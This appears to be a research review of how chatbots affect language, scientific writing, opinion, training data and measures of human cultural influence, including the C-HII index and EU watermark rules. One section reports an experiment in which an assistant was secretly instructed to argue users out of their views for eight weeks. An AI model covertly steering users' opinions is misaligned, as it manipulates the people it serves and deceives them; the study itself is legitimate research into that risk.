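Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, the share of science and technology podcast episodes containing "delve" was about 44% above the estimate (95% interval 22% to 63%). The share was about a third above the estimate in education and business podcasts, and it did not rise in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words most characteristic of ChatGPT, 28 became more common. Yakura and colleagues found no comparable rise when they repeated the analysis with earlier, false release dates.

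Use of "delve" then declined, as it did in scientific abstracts. By the last six months of data, the word was 15% less common than expected in science and technology podcasts. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained more common than expected.

The timing makes ChatGPT a likely cause, but podcasts cannot show how a word reached a speaker. Some hosts may have prepared their questions with a chatbot, and others may have picked up the word from colleagues. To test whether people pick up words directly from a chatbot, Yakura and colleagues had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with one that used one of two synonyms at random, such as "mug" or "cup". After a three-minute distraction, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 people noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

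The experiment shows a causal effect, but only over a few minutes. Yakura and colleagues note that people also pick up words from human conversation partners to a similar degree. A chatbot differs mainly in that it talks in the same way to millions of people at once.

In a smaller podcast study, *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, 14 of 20 words favoured by language models became more common, five of them significantly, while "crucial" and "realm" became significantly rarer. On average, the 20 words became about 23% more common, while their synonyms barely changed. One long-running interview show's share of all the words in the podcast collection grew from about 21% to 31%, so part of the rise could reflect the vocabulary of its host and his guests.

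These are large changes in the use of rare words. In the smaller study, "delve" rose from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words, or between one and two extra uses in roughly a hundred hours of talk. The changes show that chatbots can influence habits of speech, but not that speakers have adopted any of a chatbot's opinions.

### Convergence in papers and abstracts

Changes in written language are larger and harder to interpret. Before 2023, biomedical papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers contained far fewer marker words than papers from English-speaking countries. Holzwarth and colleagues found that the frequencies were very close by 2025, which they describe as strong linguistic convergence driven by the use of models.

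These words were selected because their use rose rapidly after ChatGPT's release, so some convergence is to be expected wherever authors use models heavily. That convergence is not evidence that the rest of the vocabulary, or the research itself, has become more alike. Authors may also still write as they always did and then have a model revise their drafts, which would help researchers whose papers once seemed less fluent to reviewers.

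The change also appears in Korean. In 2026, a Korean verb meaning "suggest" or "imply" appeared in 21.4% of Korean journal abstracts, compared with the 5.3% Lee projected from earlier years. A plain verb meaning "look into" fell to about a quarter of its expected frequency. The shift began in late 2024, a year later than in the English abstracts of the same articles. It also occurred in articles whose English abstracts showed no sign of language model use, so translation from English probably does not fully explain it.

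News writing shows a similar pattern. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) reports that words overused by GPT-4.1 became more common in news text, while matched comparison words did not. Korean news was an exception, according to Lee, perhaps because the mix of sources had changed. As with papers, the increase doesn't show whether journalists have absorbed these words or are publishing sentences written by a model.

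If models were making scientific language poorer, vocabulary might shrink. Bentley, Vidiella and colleagues (2026), in *Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts*, looked for this in abstracts posted to arXiv between 2010 and 2025. They used two regularities of language. Heaps' law describes how the number of different words *V* grows with the length of a text *N*:

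*V* = *aN*<sup>*b*</sup>.

A higher *b* means that new words keep appearing at a faster rate. Under Zipf's law, the frequency of the word ranked *r* is roughly proportional to 1/*r*<sup>α</sup>, so a higher α means that a few common words account for more of the text. In a collection of questions that both people and ChatGPT had answered, ChatGPT's answers were slightly less varied on both measures, with a *b* of 0.522 compared with 0.539 for people, and an α of 1.741 compared with 1.681.

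The arXiv abstracts did not move clearly in that direction. Vocabulary and *b* grew a little faster after 2022, and α changed little. The ranking of the most common words changed most clearly, with many more words entering lists of the top 80 or fewer words each year than before.

Bentley and colleagues had only two yearly changes after ChatGPT to compare with twelve earlier ones, and other causes are plausible. Research on language models boomed in those years and could have brought its own terms into the rankings. The number of abstracts also grew, and with *b* at 0.54, a month with 20% more text would contain about 10% more distinct words even if everyone wrote as before. The results are evidence against a rapid loss of vocabulary, but they provide little evidence on whether models enriched it.

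### Scientific output and polished prose

Language models may also change how much people write. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined 2.1 million preprints from three archives. They counted authors as adopters of language models from the first month a detector flagged one of their abstracts, then compared the adopters' later output with that of similar authors whom the detector never flagged. Adoption was associated with 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN, a social science archive. The increase was largest for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, reaching 89% on bioRxiv.

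Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that this way of dating adoption creates a rise by itself. By definition, the month before adoption contains no flagged papers, and a month without flagged papers tends to be one with few papers. If an author averages μ papers a month and the detector flags each paper with probability *p*, the expected output in that month is only

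μ(1 − *p*).

Later months return to μ, so output seems to rise even if nothing has changed. With *p* at 14.7%, the false rise is about 17%. Renault and colleagues found an apparent rise about as large when they replaced the AI detector with a rule that flagged any abstract containing "data", "paper" or "find".

Those common words flag far more papers than the detector does, which makes the false rise larger. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) replied in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*. They flagged papers at random at the detector's rate, and the rise with the real detector was still about 13% larger than with random flagging. Adding future adopters to the comparison group, which should cancel the false rise, left an increase of about 7%. Comparing early 2022 with early 2024 gave an increase of 17% or 25%, depending on the detector's threshold, but this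 comparison had no control group to account for general growth.

A positive association therefore remains, but it is well below the original 36% for arXiv. Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim that it is causal. Researchers with several papers to finish may be the ones who start using a model, in which case they would have produced the extra output anyway.

In the original study, Kusumegi and colleagues also examined how the complexity of a preprint's writing related to its chance of publication. They measured complexity by sentence length and syllables per word, and checked which preprints a journal or conference had published by June 2024. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published if they showed no signs of AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to the ICLR conference showed the same reversal.

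One interpretation is that complex prose used to indicate a careful author because it took effort and skill to write, but a model can now produce it for weak research too. However, complexity among AI-assisted papers may partly reflect how much of the text the model wrote. Reviewers might also mark down a paper because it reads like a chatbot's work. Whichever explanation is right, editors can no longer rely on fluent writing as a quick sign of quality.

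AI search may have widened what researchers read. After Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing in February 2023, visitors who reached arXiv through Bing opened books 26% more often, relative to visitors from Google. They also chose slightly newer and less-cited papers. Comparing visitors before and after the launch gives better evidence of cause than comparing adopters with non-adopters, though the chatbot may have attracted different people to Bing.

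### Covert and open persuasion

Opinion is easier to study by experiment. In two survey experiments with 19,145 participants, chatbots were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements (Chen, Kalla and Le, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, 2026). However, participants in such experiments have agreed to a political conversation. The psychologist David Rand points out that chatbots can persuade only those who engage with them, which is "a high bar to clear" (*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction*, AIhub, 2026).

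In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested AI persuasion in more ordinary use. They built a general-purpose assistant and paid registered voters in three US states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group got an assistant with secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two got an unmodified assistant, and one of these also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

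| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Shift in support for a monthly payment, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (17 to 25) |

Brackets show 95% intervals. The 1-point shift alone could easily be chance, but the broader attitude scale suggests a small real effect.

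In the covert group, basic income came up in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never encountered the argument, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings for it. Adjusting for the participants who never encountered the argument raises the estimated effect to about 0.07, still a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose habits gave the assistant more openings heard the argument over twice as often as others, but they did not change their minds any more than others did.

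Timing may account for some of the difference, because Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas a covert remark could be weeks old. In a related test with the same participants, a shift in views about social media shrank by 40% over three weeks. If the open conversation's effect faded at that rate, it would still be about six times the covert effect.

Users with the covert assistant were slightly more likely to call it biased and less willing to recommend it, so a company whose assistant argued more forcefully might lose customers. The experiment covered a single issue, and participants knew they were in a study. A company could also train a model to be more persuasive instead of only changing its instructions.

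### Why influence need not follow volume

The persuasion experiment shows how poorly the amount of text predicts its effect. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that mentioned basic income totalled 54 words. People averaged 3.0 such conversations if the assistant argued in favour and 1.8 if it argued against, so the average participant read roughly 100 to 160 words on the subject over eight weeks. The equivalent sentences in the open conversation totalled 212 words, but that conversation had ten times the effect. A sustained argument that answers a person's objections probably works differently from a passing remark.

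The AI-generated share of the web can rise without giving people a reason to think differently. Visokay and colleagues found that most of the growth in AI text has been on poorly connected sites, so much of it may not reach readers. Other pages, such as a plumber's, may say the same thing whether a person or an AI wrote them.

AI can also influence language without adding to the AI-generated share, as when a person picks up a word from a chatbot and uses it on a podcast. Yakura and colleagues simulated people who copy words from their neighbours. A source that always used one word spread it much further when it was highly connected than when it was placed at random, even among people who had no direct contact with it. A few chatbots used by hundreds of millions of people are highly connected in this way.

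Small effects could still matter at that scale. If a provider moved every voter's support by one point in the same direction, it could reverse an election decided by less than two points. But only about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting, according to figures that Velez and colleagues cite.

### Training models on generated text

AI text on the web can also affect models later trained on it. The best-known warning came from Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Later models made more errors and lost the rarer features of the original text, an effect called model collapse.

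Rare features disappear partly through chance. If a phrase has probability *q* of appearing in each of *M* generated samples, the probability that it appears in none is

(1 − *q*)<sup>*M*</sup>.

A phrase expected to appear once in a sample of model-generated text has about a 37% chance of not appearing at all. A model trained only on that sample may never produce the phrase again, so such losses accumulate over generations of models. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original data in each round of training, performance declined only slightly.

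Replacing nearly all human text in every generation is an extreme assumption, because old pages and archives remain available. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data with adding each generation's output to everything before it. Replacement made language models steadily worse, but accumulation did not. In a simplified mathematical model, replacement adds the same error each time, so the total grows without limit. With accumulation, generation *i* adds an error proportional to 1/*i*², and the sum

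1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …

never exceeds about 1.65. The result was less clean for images, where accumulation slowed the decline but models still lost details such as glasses.

Later researchers disagree about how reassuring this is. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulated synthetic data can still leave a model worse than one trained on human data alone, and *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites an argument that accumulation only delays collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), by contrast, cites a proof that models remain stable if the proportion of real data is high enough.

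Part of the dispute is about definitions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count only errors that grow without limit as collapse, so a model that merely stops improving has not collapsed by their definition. The experiments also leave out how people on the web discard some outputs, correct others and add facts the model did not have. An AI-generated share of 24% or 35% is therefore not enough to predict how much worse the next model will be.

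Developers can keep text from before ChatGPT and try to filter AI-generated text out of newer pages. But filtering cannot fully restore the earlier supply of human language, because people now use some of the models' words in their own writing and speech.

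## Whether a share can indicate cultural disempowerment

Nobody can measure human influence over culture directly, so tracking it requires an indicator that is easier to measure and changes along with it. The AI-generated share is an obvious candidate. Kulveit and colleagues argue that culture has served people's interests partly because it depended on human participation. If they are right, a rising share seems to show that this dependence is weakening.

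### What a good indicator needs

An indicator of human influence should meet four conditions:

1. It changes when human influence changes.
2. It stays the same when human influence stays the same.
3. Its values from different years are comparable.
4. It still works once people have a reason to manipulate it.

The AI-generated share can miss real losses of influence, and it can also rise when nobody has lost influence. Two imaginary societies illustrate these problems.

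### Language help and AI selection

In the first society, models edit 90% of published texts, but people choose every claim. Many of the authors write in a second language, have a model correct their drafts, and check that the meaning has survived. If AI-edited text counts, the AI-generated share is 90%, yet people still decide what the texts argue. Some may even have gained influence, such as a researcher whose weak English used to keep her papers out of international journals. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia distinguish permitted assistance from prohibited delegation, and all of these authors are using permitted assistance, at least where the rules allow language editing.

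They do lose some influence, because models now shape much of the style, and style is part of culture. An author with weak English may also not notice that a model has changed "may cause" to "causes". But these losses are much smaller than a share of 90% suggests.

In the second society, only 5% of texts are AI-made, but AI systems select what everyone reads. Suppose people publish 9,500 articles a day, models generate another 500, and a recommendation system shows each reader 20. The human authors are evenly divided over a proposed law, but the system shows mostly articles in favour. Readers then see mostly one side of the argument, although nearly all the articles they read were written by people. Weighting the share by attention does not reveal the problem, because the weighted share could also be 5%, or zero if the system showed only human-written articles.

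The AI-generated share is 18 times as high in the society with language help, where people have kept far more influence. Counting only fully AI-generated text would remove that false alarm, but the share in the other society would still be 5% at most. Real recommendation systems are less extreme than this one because engineers choose their goals and readers' clicks affect their results.

### Comparability and manipulation

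Shares from different years are comparable only if the detector catches each year's AI text equally well. Detectors miss far more text from some models than from others, so a change in the models people use can look like a change in how much they use them. The rise in the web's AI-generated share from about 2% in 2021 to 24% in 2026 is too large to dismiss for this reason, but a change of a few points between two years could easily be an artefact.

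The meaning of the label "AI-generated" can also change. An article with that label from 2023 may be a chatbot's answer that someone read and posted. One from 2026 may come from a program that chose the topic, wrote the article and published it without anyone reading it. The two count equally towards the share, although a person had much less say in the later article.

At present few people gain anything by lowering a country's measured share. That would change if a government fined publishers for a high share. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once authorities use them for control, and Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia expect any enforced rule on AI use to invite evasion. A publisher could pay someone to reword AI articles until detectors passed them. The measured share would fall, but people would have no more influence than before over what the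 articles argued.

### The case for a crude early signal

An imperfect indicator may still be useful. The unemployment rate falls when jobless people give up looking for work, and GDP leaves out unpaid housework and care. Governments rely on both because a sharp change in either usually reflects a real change in the economy, and other statistics help to explain it.

A rise in the AI-generated share is weak evidence that people are losing influence over culture if the share would probably rise anyway. Suppose it would rise in 95% of futures in which people lose influence and in 80% of those in which they don't, because models are useful either way. Someone who thought a loss was 50% likely should then raise their estimate only to 54% after seeing the share rise. A narrower signal could be much more informative. If the attention-weighted share of fully AI-generated news commentary would rise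 sharply in 60% of futures with a loss and 15% of those without, seeing such a rise should move the estimate from 50% to 80%. These probabilities are invented. There is no record of how AI-generated shares relate to cultural influence comparable to the decades of data economists have on unemployment and hardship.

The share may be better at warning of conditions that make it easier for people to lose influence over culture. Kulveit and colleagues describe how people and firms stop investing in skills that they expect machines to take over. If fully AI-generated work displaced paid writers or musicians, fewer people would learn those crafts, and people would find it harder to take the work back later. A rising share in one field would be a reason to look at pay, training and recruitment there.

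### The Cultural Human Influence Index

In June 2026 Sahoo proposed a Cultural Human Influence Index (C-HII) that adds three other measures to production. For a country or other jurisdiction,

C-HII = *w*<sub>P</sub>*P* + *w*<sub>S</sub>*S* + *w*<sub>R</sub>*R* + *w*<sub>D</sub>*D*,

where *P* stands for production, *S* for selection, *R* for participation and *D* for diversity. Each term lies between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. The production term is

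*P* = 1 − Σ α<sub>d</sub>*A*<sub>d</sub>,

where *A*<sub>d</sub> is the AI-generated share of the time people spend on cultural domain *d*, such as music, and α<sub>d</sub> is the weight given to that domain.

The selection term is the proportion of decisions about what to show people that have meaningful human oversight, with each channel weighted by its reach. Participation is the proportion of people's social time that they spend with other people rather than AI. Diversity compares the Shannon entropy of AI output with that of human culture, and is capped at 1. Entropy is higher when works are spread more evenly over more categories, such as languages.

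An invented country shows the calculation:

| Term | Data | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Production | AI has 20% of reading time, 2% of music and 10% of video, with weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 | 1 − 0.124 = 0.88 |
| Selection | Feeds have 80% of total reach and human oversight of 10% of decisions; edited outlets have 20% and 90% | 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.26 |
| Participation | 19 of every 20 social hours are with people | 0.95 |
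| Diversity | Human works are split equally among four languages; AI works are split 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% | 1.36 bits / 2 bits = 0.68 |

With equal weights, the index is 0.69. The low selection score indicates a problem that the production score alone would have hidden.

The index can also rank the two imaginary societies correctly, but only with suitable weights. Suppose participation and diversity are perfect in both. If AI-edited text counts fully against production, the society with language help scores 1 − 0.9*w*<sub>P</sub>. The society with AI selection scores 1 − 0.05*w*<sub>P</sub> − *w*<sub>S</sub>, which is lower only if *w*<sub>S</sub> is more than 0.85 times *w*<sub>P</sub>. Sahoo defines production in terms of works "primarily created by humans", so whoever calculates the index must decide whether an edited text qualifies.

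### Data, weights and offsetting

The production term requires an AI-generated share for each domain, so errors in the detectors carry over into it. It also requires records of what people read, hear and watch. Deezer has roughly the right data for music on its own service. To measure participation, Sahoo suggests combining population surveys with logs from people's devices, which would require strong privacy protections. Measuring diversity requires sorting works by language, aesthetic tradition and value framework. Language is fairly easy to classify, but researchers could disagree about how to classify value frameworks, and each scheme would produce a different entropy.

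Selection may be the hardest term to measure honestly. Sahoo defines a decision as having meaningful human oversight if someone has the authority to override the algorithm and the documented override rate exceeds a set minimum. A company could meet that minimum by overriding trivial choices, while an editor who rarely needed to intervene would fail it. Sahoo would require companies whose AI systems have a large cultural reach to report those systems' contributions to the index every quarter. Because a large decline would lead to a regulatory review, the companies would have a reason to make their data look good.

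Sahoo would have citizens' assemblies set the weights, with members chosen by lot and places guaranteed for linguistic minorities, Indigenous peoples and other communities, because experts might impose the values of the dominant culture. This is a reasonable way to settle questions of values, but it makes the results harder to compare. With weights of 0.4 for production, 0.1 for selection, 0.3 for participation and 0.2 for diversity, the invented country's index rises from 0.69 to 0.80. With 0.7 for selection and 0.1 for each of the others, it falls to 0.43. Two countries with identical cultures could therefore report very different figures. Publishing the four terms separately would avoid this.

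An assembly might also welcome AI culture that lowers the index. People who freely hand over a decision have used their influence, but they may have less of it afterwards. Sahoo thinks governments should respect the assembly's choice while keeping the means to reverse it later, and admits that this tension can't be neatly resolved.

The terms can offset one another because the index is a weighted sum. If selection in the invented country fell from 0.26 to 0.06 while diversity rose from 0.68 to 0.88, the index would stay at 0.69. People would have lost most of their remaining control over selection, and the rise in diversity could come from a company offering its model's stories in more languages. Diversity does not measure human influence, so a society in which AI made and selected everything, and people talked only to AI, would still score 0.25 if the AI's output was varied enough.

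A geometric mean, which multiplies the terms instead of adding them, would make it harder for one term to offset another. With equal weights, the same change would lower the index from 0.62 to 0.46. The United Nations switched its Human Development Index to a geometric mean in 2010 for a similar reason.

Sahoo proposes a review whenever any single term falls by more than a set number of points within 12 months, whatever happens to the total. This would catch the sudden drop in selection but could miss a gradual one. With a threshold of five points, selection could fall by four points a year, from 0.60 to 0.20 over a decade, without triggering a review. Sahoo argues that cultural harm could not spread undetected to politics and the economy for longer than one monitoring period, provided the measurements are accurate and the rules are enforced. A slow decline is a counterexample, and gradual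 disempowerment would involve this kind of decline. Comparing each term with its value five or ten years earlier would be a simple remedy.

### Watermarks and provenance records

Companies can also record AI involvement when their models produce something, so researchers don't have to infer it from style. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required this since 2 August 2026. The law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that an amendment in July postponed the act's rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 but left the substance of these transparency duties unchanged. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, and Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) notes that this grace period has expired.

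The duty to mark output covers text, images, audio and video, and applies to providers outside the EU if people use the output in the EU. But the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* lists several exemptions, including source code and standard editing. It also confirms that nobody has to label content retroactively.

A voluntary code of practice sets out how providers can comply. Its 190 signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. PPC Land reports that the code requires a watermark in free-form text of more than 200 tokens (about 150 words). Many social media posts and product descriptions are shorter.

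Companies apply the rules differently. Anthropic's new Claude models watermark text worldwide because the company has no durable way to limit the watermark to one region, according to its *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that OpenAI marks eligible ChatGPT output in the EU and lets API customers opt in anywhere.

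Incomplete coverage could make a watermark-based share far too low. Suppose that half of new articles are AI-generated, that 80% of those come from providers with a watermark, that 60% of these come from a product and region where it is switched on, and that 75% of the remainder are long enough and lightly enough edited for it to survive. The measured share would be

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.75 = 18%.

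If coverage doubled the next year, the measured share would double to 36% even if AI use had not changed. Any watermark-based series that starts in 2026 will have this problem until coverage settles. The stock share would take even longer to settle. If about a quarter of an archive's pages are new each year, as the recent growth of the web's stock share suggests, about three-quarters would still predate the law a year after it took effect.

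Researchers also need access to every provider's test, because each provider has its own key and Claude's test cannot detect ChatGPT's text. Anthropic promised a detection service in August, and OpenAI said in October, in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, that it would give researchers access first. A survey would have to run every test on every page. Ten tests that each wrongly flag 0.1% of human pages would together wrongly flag about 1%, which is easy to correct for when the rates are known.

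Even with full coverage, watermarks would not show who had the ideas. Anthropic says its test cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. Light proofreading may leave too few of Claude's words to register, but a translation carries the full watermark because Claude chose every word. A Korean researcher who wrote every sentence of a paper and had Claude translate it would therefore count as an AI user.

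For images and other media, many companies attach a signed record of origin to the file, using a standard called C2PA. Camera makers use it too, so a record can be evidence that a picture came from a camera, whereas no text watermark can show that a human wrote a text. But a missing record proves very little. OpenAI warns that uploading or converting a file can strip its metadata, and that older content never had any. If 10% of a platform's images had an AI record, 5% had a camera record and 85% had neither, the AI-generated share could be anywhere from 10% to 95%, assuming the records were accurate.

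### Mandatory labels

Article 50 also requires visible labels on some published content, but this duty covers much less text. Organisations and professionals must label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless it has had human review or is under editorial control. The European Commission specifies that someone with relevant knowledge must examine the substance, or an editor must have real authority to change or reject the text, and that spell-checking does not count as review. The law does not cover personal, non-professional use.

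A newspaper can therefore publish an article without a label if a model writes it and an editor checks it. If every European publisher complied, the labelled share could be close to zero even if models wrote most of the news. The share would still be informative because it would count texts on public affairs whose substance nobody had reviewed, which is closer to a loss of human influence than a count of AI wording is. But enforcement is difficult, since a publisher that skips human review to save money may well skip the label too.

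Under China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, AI services must add visible labels and marks in file metadata, and platforms must check for those marks and label the posts that carry them. A platform's count of labelled posts could provide a lower bound on the number of AI-generated posts there. The count would miss text that someone had copied out of a marked file, and it would not cover platforms outside the rules' reach.

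### Surveys

Detectors, watermarks and labels mostly do not show who chose a text's claims, but researchers can survey authors about whether a model suggested the topic, the argument or only the wording. The answers would distinguish authors who had help with language from those who delegated the work.

People may not answer honestly. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia expect authors to declare less if they suspect that declaring AI use invites scrutiny. A technique called randomised response offers some protection. Each author privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell what an individual "yes" means, but if a fraction *y* of all authors say "yes", the true share is

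2*y* − 1.

If 70% say "yes", about 40% really let a model choose some of their claims. With 1,000 authors, this estimate has a margin of error of nearly six percentage points, compared with about three for a direct question that everyone answers honestly.

Surveys of readers could help measure how the articles people read are selected. People can often say whether they found an article through a friend, a newspaper's front page, a feed or a chatbot. Researchers would need information from the company that runs the feed or chatbot to learn why it chose the article, since readers cannot tell.
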